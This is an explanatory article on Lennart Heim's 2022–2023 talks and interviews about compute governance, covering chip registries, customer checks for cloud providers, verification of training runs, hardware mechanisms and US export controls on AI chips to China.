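# Lennart Heim's talks on compute governance to the effective altruism community, 2022–2023

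## Who Lennart Heim is and what record of the talks exists

Lennart Heim, an engineer who moved into policy research, was one of the people who worked out the idea of compute governance in detail. Compute governance is the use of computing power to influence the development of artificial intelligence. The most capable AI systems need thousands of specialised chips, so a government that knows who holds those chips, or decides who may buy them, gains some influence over who builds such systems. In 2022 and 2023, Heim explained the idea to many audiences, including the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of its members consider advanced AI one of the gravest risks humanity faces.

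Heim studied computer engineering at ETH Zürich and RWTH Aachen and worked on wireless and embedded systems before turning to policy. He came to policy partly through forecasting. In RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* (2024), a short interview, Heim recalls hearing about Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied unusually accurate forecasters, then attending a calibration workshop and joining CSET-Foretell, a public forecasting platform. He says he habitually asks whether a trend is linear or exponential, and alerts policymakers when it is exponential. The trend that mattered most to him was the amount of computing used for AI. He also co-founded Epoch, a research group that collects data on how developers train AI models.

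In autumn 2021 Heim published a four-part series, "Transformative AI and Compute", on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. ("Transformative AI" means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.) The second part covered forecasting how much computing power would be available. *Compute governance and conclusions* (Heim 2021), the third part, posted on 14 October, turned to policy. Heim had therefore published the core of his argument to this community before the talks began.

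During 2022 and 2023 Heim worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where, according to Lawfare's *Lennart Heim*, he was a Research Fellow and led the work on compute governance. In January 2024 he moved to RAND, the American policy research institute, where he led a team on compute and taught AI policy at its graduate school until December 2025. He now works independently in Washington on semiconductors and AI policy, and advises governments and AI companies. GovAI's *Lennart Heim* still lists him as an adjunct fellow and includes many of his publications. Some of the best known, such as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and *Training Compute Thresholds*, came out in 2024, so they are a good guide to his later thinking but a less reliable one to what he told audiences a year or two earlier.

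### What compute is and how to count it

In his annotated bibliography, *Transformative AI and Compute Reading list*, Heim uses "compute" as shorthand for computational resources, meaning the infrastructure that AI needs for training and inference. He last revised the list substantially in November 2023.

Training produces a model from a huge collection of numbers that start with more or less random values. Computers feed the model data, measure how far its output is from the right one, adjust every number slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. A single training run can occupy many chips for months. Inference is the use of the finished model. Each answer takes very little computing by comparison, but there are a great many answers. Heim's list collects estimates from the early 2020s that put inference's share of machine-learning computing at 60 per cent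 at Google, 80 to 90 per cent according to Nvidia, and 90 per cent at Amazon's cloud business. A policy that regulates training therefore applies when a model is created, but covers the smaller part of the computing.

Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying and adding decimal numbers, and most of these calculations can be done at the same time. An AI chip is built to do very many of them in parallel and to fetch the numbers from memory quickly. Nvidia's A100 and H100 were the standard examples in 2022 and 2023. A 2020 study by Saif Khan at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Heim lists first in his readings on the subject, found that such chips were ten to a thousand times faster at machine learning than general-purpose processors. Because of that gap, a developer cannot simply use ordinary computers when AI chips are hard to get.

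One multiplication or addition of this kind is an operation, often abbreviated FLOP. The size of a training run is the total number of operations it takes, which anyone who knows the hardware can work out:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running time

An A100 chip can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second in a number format common in training. A developer running 1,000 of them for 60 days at 40 per cent of that peak would perform about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per chip per hour, the run would cost a little under three million dollars. Heim discussed runs of roughly this scale in mid-2023 in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come*, where he spoke of orders of more than 1,000 chips for a couple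 of months and of training costs in the single-digit millions of dollars.

Ben Cottier estimated in 2023 that the cost of the largest final training runs was growing about tenfold every two years. Heim also lists this estimate.

Compute, data and algorithms are the three inputs to a modern AI system. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, which researchers call algorithmic efficiency. A count of the operations that went into a model therefore gives only a rough idea of what the model can do, and every policy based on such counts has this weakness.

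### The search for EA Global recordings

EA Global is the effective altruism movement's main conference series. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a non-profit, runs it several times a year in cities such as London, San Francisco and Boston. CEA also supports smaller conferences, called EAGx, that local organisers run. The programme includes talks, but many people come mainly for one-to-one meetings. CEA films some of the talks and posts them on YouTube.

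There is no known recording or transcript of an EA Global talk by Heim. When CEA announced its 2022 recordings, from London, San Francisco, Washington and several EAGx events, it highlighted several talks, none of them by Heim. The closest in subject was about the three exponential trends behind AI progress (hardware, algorithms and spending). CEA's 2023 selection did not include him either. About forty episodes of Bergman's audio feed of conference talks, *EAG Talks*, most of them from conferences in 2022 to 2024, include AI talks by Ethan Perez, Buck Shlegeris, David Krueger and Evan Hubinger, but none by Heim.

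This is weak evidence that he never spoke there. CEA's announcements highlighted a handful of talks out of more than a hundred. To save money, CEA recorded fewer sessions than usual at some of its 2023 conferences. It also checks with speakers before publishing, and a speaker who works with governments may well prefer to keep a session private. At the Boston conference that year, CEA made audio recordings of most talks and planned to turn many of them into written posts, so a talk could be published as text without appearing as a video. When a reader suggested that volunteers film the remaining sessions on their phones, CEA doubted that the result would justify the work. A talk at EA Global in these years could easily have left no record. Heim may have given one or several, but nobody can check the wording, so any claim about what he said there has to rest on other evidence.

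### The introductory talk of 2023

The closest thing to a surviving talk is "Introduction to Compute Governance", which Heim's reading list links to. The list labels it a virtual talk from 2023 but doesn't include the host or occasion. The abstract on the list matches, almost word for word, the description of a talk that the effective altruism group in Berlin scheduled for its monthly meetup on 26 June 2023.

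The Berlin evening was small. On the event's page, eleven people said they would come and five said they might. The organisers planned about 45 minutes for the presentation and questions, followed by snacks and discussion. The two descriptions are nearly identical apart from the switch between "I" and "he", so Heim seems to have had a standard introduction to the subject by mid-2023 and to have given it to more than one audience. If he spoke at an EA Global conference around that time, he probably gave this talk or something close to it, though that is a guess.

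Heim planned to open with recent events in compute and AI and their relevance to compute governance. The abstract does not name the events, but they likely included the controls that the United States placed on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, which come up in several of his interviews. On 21 June, five days before the Berlin meetup, *Foreign Policy* published an article about the controls, "Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls", which Heim wrote with Tim Fist and Jordan Schneider.

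Heim then made his central argument, that the "unique properties and state of compute affairs" make compute a particularly governable "node", a point at which an outsider can step in. In the reading list he gives the properties as quantifiability, rivalrousness and excludability: officials can count compute, two users cannot use the same chip at full capacity at once, and a seller can refuse a buyer. Compute has these properties because chips are physical objects. The state of affairs is the current concentration of the supply chain in a few companies, which could change, so an argument based on the properties should last longer than one based on that concentration.

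Heim then planned to turn to hardware-enabled mechanisms, functions built into a chip that help verify or limit its use. One purpose he gave for them was "providing assurances", so that a developer or country could show others that it was following a rule.

The last part was GovAI's policy work, which by then included advice to two governments on who should get publicly funded compute. In 2022 Heim and Markus Anderljung, a colleague at GovAI, had responded to a British review of the country's future computing needs. They suggested that access should favour research on safety and on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and that irresponsible actors should get none. They advised the American task force planning a national AI research resource to give academics access to models that others had already trained, through an interface that keeps the model on its owner's computers.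 Both proposals would provide compute, or the use of models trained with it, under certain conditions. People easily overlook this side of compute governance next to export bans, but Heim's reading list includes it, defining the field as monitoring, restricting or promoting access to compute.

### Interviews from the same months

Podcasts are the best sources for what Heim actually said, as opposed to what he planned to cover. The best by far is his 80,000 Hours interview, which appeared with a full transcript on 22 June 2023, four days before the Berlin meetup. 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation that grew out of the effective altruism movement, so its audience overlaps heavily with that of EA Global. The host, Rob Wiblin, also pressed Heim for answers in a way that a 45-minute introduction rarely allows. When Wiblin asked whether it would be practical to stop people from amassing large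 amounts of compute in advance, Heim began with "Open question". He then said he was optimistic because fewer than 100 actors in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering chips on that scale. The transcript therefore includes his doubts as well as his proposals, which an abstract is too short to do.

The Future of Life Institute's *Lennart Heim on Compute Governance* (2023) followed the structure of his argument most closely. The institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, released the episode on 6 April. After discussing AI risk and why compute deserves attention, Heim and the host spent about nine minutes on monitoring compute, six on restricting it and seven on subsidising it. The reading list uses the same three categories in the same order. They later discussed the United States and China, unintended consequences, and how AI compares with nuclear energy.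 The institute describes an earlier episode, from March, as being about how to forecast AI progress by studying the hardware, which relates more to Heim's work at Epoch than to his policy proposals.

ChinaTalk's *AI Compute 101*, from February 2023, is the earliest of the dated interviews and the least connected to the effective altruism community. Jordan Schneider hosted it with Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry. The conversation began with what compute is and went on to whether smugglers could get around the new export controls, so it is more useful on chips and geopolitics than on the largest AI models. Schneider said he had been obsessed with Heim's compute syllabus for the past few weeks, so some version of the reading list was already circulating that winter.

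High Impact Engineers, a group that helps engineers find socially useful work, recorded Engineered for Impact's *AI compute governance with Lennart Heim*, an undated conversation from Heim's GovAI period. Nearly nine minutes cover promising ways of using compute for governance, and about four then cover when compute will stop being viable for that purpose. Heim was evidently discussing the limits of compute governance with sympathetic audiences while he was still recommending it. Some twenty minutes near the end are career advice on who suits AI governance work, how to test one's fit for it, and whether to choose technical research instead.

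At least one of Heim's talks has a public transcript, but it is from a later period and a different setting. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, given at a Washington meeting run by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, Heim told an audience he estimated at 200 or 300 people that technical AI policy had been a niche subject when he started "four or five years ago". If he was counting from the 2021 series, the talk took place in about 2025 or 2026.

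These sources cover the three tasks of government unevenly. Heim discusses monitoring chips and restricting their sale in nearly all of the interviews. Compute thresholds, which attach legal duties to a model once its training passes a set number of operations, appear neither in the abstract of the 2023 talk nor among the listed topics of the April and High Impact Engineers episodes. Heim mentions them in the reading list, in a note on President Biden's executive order on AI, which came out at the end of October 2023, four months after the Berlin meetup. The papers he co-wrote are therefore a much better source on thresholds than anything he is known to have told an audience in those two years.

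## Tracking who has AI chips and what they are used for

In 2021 Heim saw compute governance mostly as a way to keep chips away from careless developers. In *Transformative AI and Compute*, his series of that year, he wrote that people in the field seemed to agree on restricting access for "less cautious actors", though not yet on how. By June 2023 his emphasis had changed. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said the work was often mostly about monitoring: seeing what is going on, and letting developers make commitments that others can verify. Export controls and compute thresholds both depend on monitoring, because an official who doesn't know where the chips are can't tell whether a buyer has passed them on or whether a developer has trained a model above a legal limit.

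### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

The 2021 series gave three reasons why compute might be easier to govern than talent, ideas or data. Supercomputers fill buildings the size of football fields, they need a lot of electricity and cooling water, and very few companies make the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reworked these reasons into four properties. It combined floor space and energy into detectability, kept the concentrated supply chain, and added excludability and quantifiability, two of the three properties in Heim's reading list. The 2021 series had also mentioned quantifiability, but mainly as something that helps analysts.

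Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs to AI on all four:

| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

These are judgements, but the ordering is hard to dispute. Anyone can copy an algorithm once its inventor has published it. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed. Data can be measured in gigabytes, but as Heim pointed out to Wiblin, a gigabyte of Wikipedia is more useful to a developer than a gigabyte of Reddit, and there is no agreed measure of the difference. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, by contrast, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

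Most industries face rules on how people use a product, but Sastry and colleagues give a reason for governments to look at how AI models are trained. A finished model is a file that thieves can steal or its developer can post online, and a single copy runs on modest hardware that nobody would notice. Inspecting the model itself doesn't help much yet. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes current techniques for understanding the inner workings of AI systems as inadequate for proving anything reliably to another party, and lists compute among the most promising areas for verification.

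### The supply chain that makes chips countable

A company such as Nvidia designs AI chips but doesn't own a factory to make them. It sends each design to a fabrication plant, or fab, usually one of TSMC's in Taiwan, which prints many copies of the circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. To print the finest features, the fab needs extreme ultraviolet light machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. TSMC or a specialist firm then cuts up the wafer and packages the chips. The finished chips go back to Nvidia, which sells them mostly to companies with large data centres. Many of these companies rent the chips out by the hour.

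Market shares from 2020 to 2023, collected by Sastry and colleagues, show how concentrated this supply chain was. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip. TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract manufacturing of advanced chips. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor is unlikely to appear quickly. Some analysts think a fab could make high-end chips without them, though much less efficiently.

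The best place to start counting AI chips is the plant where they are fabricated. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) estimated that fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make efficient AI chips. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) There are more packaging plants, so Shavit wanted secure transport between production steps, with the most recent holder responsible for anything that goes missing.

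### Recording sales and finding data centres

In mid-2023 AI chips were on open sale and nobody kept track of them. Under a registry, chipmakers, sellers and resellers would each report every transfer, and an auditor would compare the entries with the chips in the racks. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to forge. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues still considered it an open question how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip. They worried less about secret production, because building an undeclared fab anywhere near the state of the art would be enormously difficult.

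A registry would miss chips sold before it began. Shavit counted hundreds of thousands of these in 2023 and doubted that governments could locate them all. The registry would also lose track of any chip that a smuggler diverts after its last accurate entry. And because it would record only ownership, it could not distinguish a bank's use of chips from a weapons laboratory's.

Large data centres are easier to find than individual chips. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of more than roughly 100 megawatts existed in 2023, and satellites can pick out most of these buildings. However, most big data centres contain ordinary servers and look much the same from above as those with AI chips. An owner could also hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, at a higher cost. Another way to find large data centres is to have owners report them.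 President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Heim gave Wiblin two figures for how large a holding of chips should concern a government. He mentioned the small group of users who order more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months, and a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips. The table converts both figures into operations using the formula from the previous section, assuming 40 per cent of peak speed throughout, and compares the results with models of the time.

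| Training run | Operations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| 1,000 A100s for 60 days | 6.5 × 10²³ |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 5,000 A100s for six months | 9.8 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | roughly 10²⁵ |
| 5,000 H100s for six months | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |

So the 1,000-chip user could match the training compute of a leading model from the year before, while 5,000 A100s running for half a year would provide almost exactly as much as GPT-4 used. Heim's figure of 5,000 suited the chips of 2022 but is too high for newer ones. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so about 1,600 of them would reach GPT-4's total in the same six months. A registry therefore has to record the type of chip as well as the number, and any cut-off based on the number of chips needs revising with each generation.

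### Checking the customers of compute providers

Most AI developers rent their chips, so the owner listed in a chip registry is often a cloud company that doesn't know what its customers are doing. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require these companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks must.

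The duty would begin at a total number of operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount that developers had used for GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, which would have covered only a handful of models. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out a customer's running total without looking at any code or data. As a customer approached the line, the provider would have to:

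- establish the company's legal identity, its directors, and everyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it;
- check those details against government registers;
- ask in general terms what the computing is for, and whether the customer is renting it on to someone else;
- watch for changes, such as a customer who said it would run a finished model but whose usage looks like training;
- keep records, and report customers who match a "high-risk" profile to the government.

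Egan and Heim wanted the Department of Commerce to run the scheme. One attraction is that a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government can't recall a chip once it has left the country. Heim also told Wiblin that if someone used a rented system for, say, a disinformation campaign, the police could call the provider and have it switched off, though he said he had not pushed this idea much.

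The banking precedent also shows how reporting rules can fail. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Some customers then began splitting their deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. A developer could likewise divide a large project between accounts or providers. Egan and Heim proposed that providers share information to prevent this, but American antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. Cost is a smaller concern. Financial firms in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022, but they check millions of customers, and this scheme would involve very few.

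The more serious gap is that some of the biggest developers don't rent their chips. Google trains on its own chips in its own data centres, so it has no outside provider to vet it. Egan and Heim noticed this and allowed for a wider definition of "provider" that would make such companies monitor and record their own use, but they didn't develop the idea. Their scheme also doesn't cover small specialised models, including some that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons.

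Even when a customer is covered, the provider knows how much computing they used but not what they used it for. Heim gave the example of a bill for a large number of chip-hours, which could be for one big training run, ten small ones, or a finished model answering questions. The pattern of use gives some clues. For example, a cluster that serves the public needs constant internet traffic, while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored nearby. But a determined customer could disguise this pattern.

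### Verifying what a training run did

Shavit's proposal is the most complete attempt to close this gap. Heim recommended it to Wiblin's listeners but warned that it rested on many open questions. It involves a "Prover", who owns the chips and wants to keep its models and data secret, and a "Verifier", such as a regulator or a rival government, who wants to know that nobody has trained a forbidden model.

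During training, each chip holds a piece of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would pause it, copy those weights to the owner's storage and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice only the same weights can produce. The Verifier would later get only the hash. The Prover would keep a transcript of the run, including the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model at intervals. To check a hash, the two sides would load the transcript onto a small cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection. They would repeat a few short stretches of the training and see whether the results roughly matched. If they did, the Verifier could run agreed tests on the transcript, such as how many operations the run took or how well the model writes attack code, without seeing the raw material.

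All of this fails if the Prover tampers with the chips or hides the ones that matter, so inspectors would also examine a random sample by hand. The sample can be surprisingly small. If the Verifier checks once for each period of T days, the number of chips it must inspect each time is

s ≥ ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT)))

where p is the chance of detection the Verifier wants, H the size of the run in operations, a the operations one chip can do in a day, C the number of chips the Prover owns, and f the average number of copies a chip saves per day.

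Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model of PaLM's size. Squeezed into 30 days, the run needs about 990 chips, or 1 per cent of the stock. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, 95 per cent of those chips will have saved at least one. A chip picked at random therefore has slightly less than a 1 per cent chance of carrying the evidence, and inspectors who examine about 245 chips a month will find at least one such chip nine times out of ten. That is about 3,000 inspections a year. For a run of GPT-3's size the figure is 24,300, and for one of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations it is only 60, because so large a run can't avoid using a big share of the chips. (Copies from before a run passes the legal limit prove nothing, so Shavit's guarantee applies to runs of at least twice the limit.)

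Shavit also estimated that catching a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That is fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employed in 2021. With ten times as many chips, catching the same run would take about ten times as many inspectors.

The main difficulty, more than staffing, is that nobody has a proven method for the Verifier to check a transcript. The closest existing technique, proof of learning, was designed to show who owns a model, and researchers have since found ways to fool it. Shavit's version has to withstand a cheater with more resources, who knows the true history of the run and might spend more on faking it than the run itself cost. The built-in software also cannot reliably tell AI training from a climate simulation, so some chips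 would have to be exempt at first. Heim called the missing piece "proof of non-training", a way to show that a chip was used for something other than training.

### Mechanisms built into the chip

Shavit's scheme needs chips that record their own activity in a form that is hard to falsify. Such recording is one kind of hardware-enabled mechanism. In December 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described growing interest in using such mechanisms to protect security without intrusive surveillance (CNAS 2024).

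Consumer products already contain similar functions. An iPhone runs only Apple's operating system and, for the most part, only apps Apple has approved. Nvidia once limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that gamers could buy them. A call for grant applications, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, cites both as signs that engineers could build something comparable for AI.

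Heim drew a gloomier lesson from Nvidia's case. The limit worked at first because mining Ethereum reads memory in a distinctive pattern, which the card could recognise. Then Nvidia accidentally published software without the limit, hackers stole some of the company's source code in 2022, and users eventually got around the limit. AI training has no single pattern to look for, and governments would have far stronger reasons than gamers or miners to break such a limit. In his experience, policymakers "just always love hardware" and assume it will work. He thought, roughly, that "everything eventually gets broken" and that the question is how much breaking it costs. He guessed that a way to listen in on iPhone conversations would cost an attacker $100 million, and Apple had needed years to make it that expensive.

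Heim was keener on mechanisms that let an honest developer prove what it had done than on ones that slow a chip down or switch it off. He also thought they would work better in a cloud data centre, where the user never touches the hardware and the provider can reset it after each rental.

Progress since then has been modest. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed flexHEG, an addition to AI chips whose rules authorised parties could later change by updating its software. According to the LessWrong post *Can hardware save us from software*, flexHEG projects received about 4 million dollars in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month. The same post says the devices were not ready for use and no flexHEG project was still active. Four million dollars is very little next to Heim's guess about the iPhone, and a mechanism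 meant to hold between the United States and China would face much better-funded attackers. Research has continued, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) surveys the options in detail. For now, a government that wants to track AI chips has to rely on records, inspections and the cooperation of cloud companies.

### Objections on privacy, power and dispersed hardware

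Heim usually told people worried about their own computers that he had no interest in their machines. "I'm not worried about your single GPU", he told Wiblin, or even about hundreds. He estimated that the chips he wanted to govern were probably less than 1 per cent of all chips. Shavit went further and called it ethically unacceptable to police people's personal machines.

Monitoring how AI chips are used could expose companies' confidential information. Netflix can run on Amazon's servers, even though Amazon owns a rival streaming service, because Amazon can't see what Netflix is doing there. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look. A customer check based on billing data would preserve this confidentiality, but closer monitoring of workloads might not. Sastry and colleagues add that a regulator holding detailed reports on every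 frontier developer would be an extremely attractive target for spies, and that its staff might later go to work for one of those developers.

The objection about power is harder to answer. Heim floated the idea of a "compute bank", a set of data centres under an international agency that would decide who gets to use them, without endorsing it. Whoever ran such a bank could shut out a political opponent as easily as a terrorist. Other critics expect large AI companies to use licensing to keep out small competitors. Heim replied that the rules would affect only the few firms that can afford the largest training runs. That protects small companies for now, but it doesn't constrain the people running the system. Sastry and colleagues suggest guardrails, including procedural safeguards, regular review of which technologies the rules cover, and a limit to risks serious enough to justify acting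 in advance. These suggestions are sensible but brief, and a government that wanted to abuse the system could drop the guardrails. In the interview, Wiblin left civil liberties for a later episode, and Heim agreed that people should be careful not to enable a surveillance state, but neither said how to avoid doing so.

Some developers might avoid the system by spreading their training over many small sites or over consumer graphics cards. In 2023 this was much less efficient, because large training runs need chips that exchange data very quickly and consumer cards do so slowly. Sastry and colleagues accept that better methods for dispersed training could make compute harder to detect. In Shavit's account, the amount of untracked hardware determines the smallest run that inspectors can reliably catch. Wiblin worried that, as training methods improve, dangerous models would eventually need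 too little compute to be caught, and that people might be able to train them at home in about ten years. Heim didn't dispute this trend, but he thought that monitoring the largest runs would give people some years to prepare defences.

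## Restricting the export of AI chips

Governments had already begun to restrict chips when Heim gave his talks. On 7 October 2022 the United States required a licence to sell the best AI chips to China and said it would normally refuse one. "It's out there, so compute governance is happening," Heim told Wiblin and Harris in June 2023. He used to add that there was not much knowledge behind it.

### What the October 2022 rule covered

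The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, gave its reasons in the rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military planning and watch its own citizens. Many earlier controls had applied only when the seller knew of a forbidden use. China's policy of merging civilian and military research made such uses hard to spot, so BIS applied the new rule to the whole country.

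A chip needed an export licence if it passed both a limit on speed and a limit on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Speed was scored by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip performed per second by the number of bits in each value, and the limit was 4,800. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. The limit on data exchange was 600 gigabytes a second. This picked out data-centre chips, because large training runs need fast links between chips and gaming cards don't have them. Heim told Wiblin that a limit on speed alone would have covered gaming cards immediately and perhaps a MacBook within five years.

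He also thought many people had the wrong chips in mind. "Those are not the chips which go on tanks or rockets," he said, because one of them would drain the vehicle's battery almost immediately. The chips in weapons are closer to the one in a washing machine. Engineers use supercomputers earlier, to simulate a missile's flight or a nuclear explosion. The rule targeted that work and AI training, and could do little about weapons that China already knew how to build.

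BIS also restricted chip-making equipment, because a ban on chips would achieve little if China could make its own. The Dutch government had already blocked exports of ASML's most advanced machines to China by never approving a licence. The Netherlands and Japan then adopted rules similar to the American ones, but maintained that their rules had little to do with those of the US. Heim pointed out that ASML depends on American lasers and software, which gave the US a way to put pressure on the Dutch government. Even a stolen machine would be of limited use, because ASML's engineers maintain its machines in customers' factories.

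### What Heim expected of the controls

Heim was more confident about the equipment controls than about the chip controls, which he called "more debatable" but supported on balance. He hoped they would calm the race to build advanced AI, because the usual objection to slowing down, "But China", would be weaker if China was unlikely to take the lead. He would have preferred a treaty. He told Wiblin that he was no China expert and had been drawn into the subject because it involved chips. He also said that winning a race with China would not solve the problem of governing AI.

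Heim expected the restrictions to have little immediate effect, since Chinese companies still had plenty of older chips. The handicap would come later, from having to keep using them. He said that the compute used for the largest training runs was doubling every six months, which is a sixteenfold increase in two years. If chips double in speed over the same two years, an American developer needs eight times as many chips as before, while a developer with only the old chips needs sixteen times as many. After four years, the figures are 64 and 256.

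But this works only if the rule limits chips' processing speed, and the 2022 rule did not. It allowed any processing speed as long as a chip's links to other chips stayed below 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia promptly cut the links on its best chips to 400 gigabytes a second and kept selling them to China with their processing speed unchanged. Heim guessed that this added 10 per cent to the cost of training a leading model, "maybe 30%, if you're really lucky", which a determined developer would pay. He wanted restrictions that raised the cost tenfold or more.

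### The redesigned chips and the 2023 revision

BIS came to a similar view in October 2023, when it reported in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* that chips its original rule did not restrict could train AI models nearly as well as those it did. It dropped the limit on links between chips, as the National Law Review noted, and kept the speed score limit of 4,800. The table applies both rules to Nvidia's published specifications.

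| Chip | Speed score | Links (GB per second) | Licence for China under 2022 rule | Licence for China under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 (redesigned A100) | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 (redesigned H100) | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

In the revision, BIS also added a measure of density to stop buyers from combining many small chips in place of one big one. Density is the speed score divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. A chip scoring as little as 1,600 now fell under the strictest controls if its density was at least 5.92. An A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, giving it a density of about 6.04. Cut into thirds, it would make three chips that each score 1,664 at the same density and still need a licence, while quarters would each score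 1,248, too low for the rule to apply.

A second, looser tier covered chips below those limits with either a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to narrowly miss both tests, with a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Because the speed of links between chips no longer counted, Nvidia gave the H20 very fast links, after slowing them on its export chips a year earlier. To spare gaming cards, BIS exempted chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, unless they scored 4,800 or more.

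BIS also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China, though it expected to approve most sales there. It extended the requirement to companies headquartered in China as well, wherever they operated. Some exporters complained that only a small group of specialists could follow the 2022 rule and that cautious firms would stop legitimate sales. BIS rejected the first complaint but simplified the calculations.

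### Smuggling, rented chips and location checks

Redesigned chips were a legal way around the controls. *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (CNAS, 2023) summarises Heim's article in *Foreign Policy* that June, which dealt mainly with smuggling and renting chips. The full version, *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023), cited press reports that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China and that the country's main nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained some. The chips usually fit in a shoebox. According to officials interviewed for another study, the Russian and Chinese militaries could set up a shell company in days, while American investigators could take years to discover the smuggling.

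They proposed a chip registry, with BIS checking a random sample to see whether the registered owners still had their chips. They estimated that 5,000 checks a year, costing less than $5 million, would give more than 90 per cent confidence that nobody was smuggling enough chips for a supercomputer. Ordinary sampling supports this. If a share *f* of the chips is missing, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one gap is

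1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With five million chips on the register, 5,000 checks would have a 90 per cent chance of exposing a loss of about 2,300. A loss of 50,000 would probably show up within the first 230 checks. But the plan depends on honest registration, and inspectors would have to work out whether a missing chip had been smuggled or thrown away.

A chip could also report its own location. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. However, someone who extracts the key could answer from anywhere. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location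 check on exported AI chips.

Renting chips was harder to deal with, and in 2023 it was legal. iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company that the United States had blacklisted over human rights abuses, was renting Nvidia chips it could not buy. Schneider and colleagues nevertheless opposed a ban on renting to Chinese customers, because those customers would turn to foreign providers that the US government had no practical way to control. They preferred identity checks on large customers. If Chinese cloud companies with data centres abroad refused to cooperate, the US government could restrict the chips sold to them.

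### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In the 2023 interview, Heim suggested that chips might go only to countries that enforced common rules on their use. The Biden administration attempted controls on a similar scale in its last week. Its AI diffusion rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, expanded the controls on chips and added controls on the weights of some advanced models. Under its worldwide licensing system, close allies could buy chips freely and most other countries faced caps. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, two days before compliance was due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

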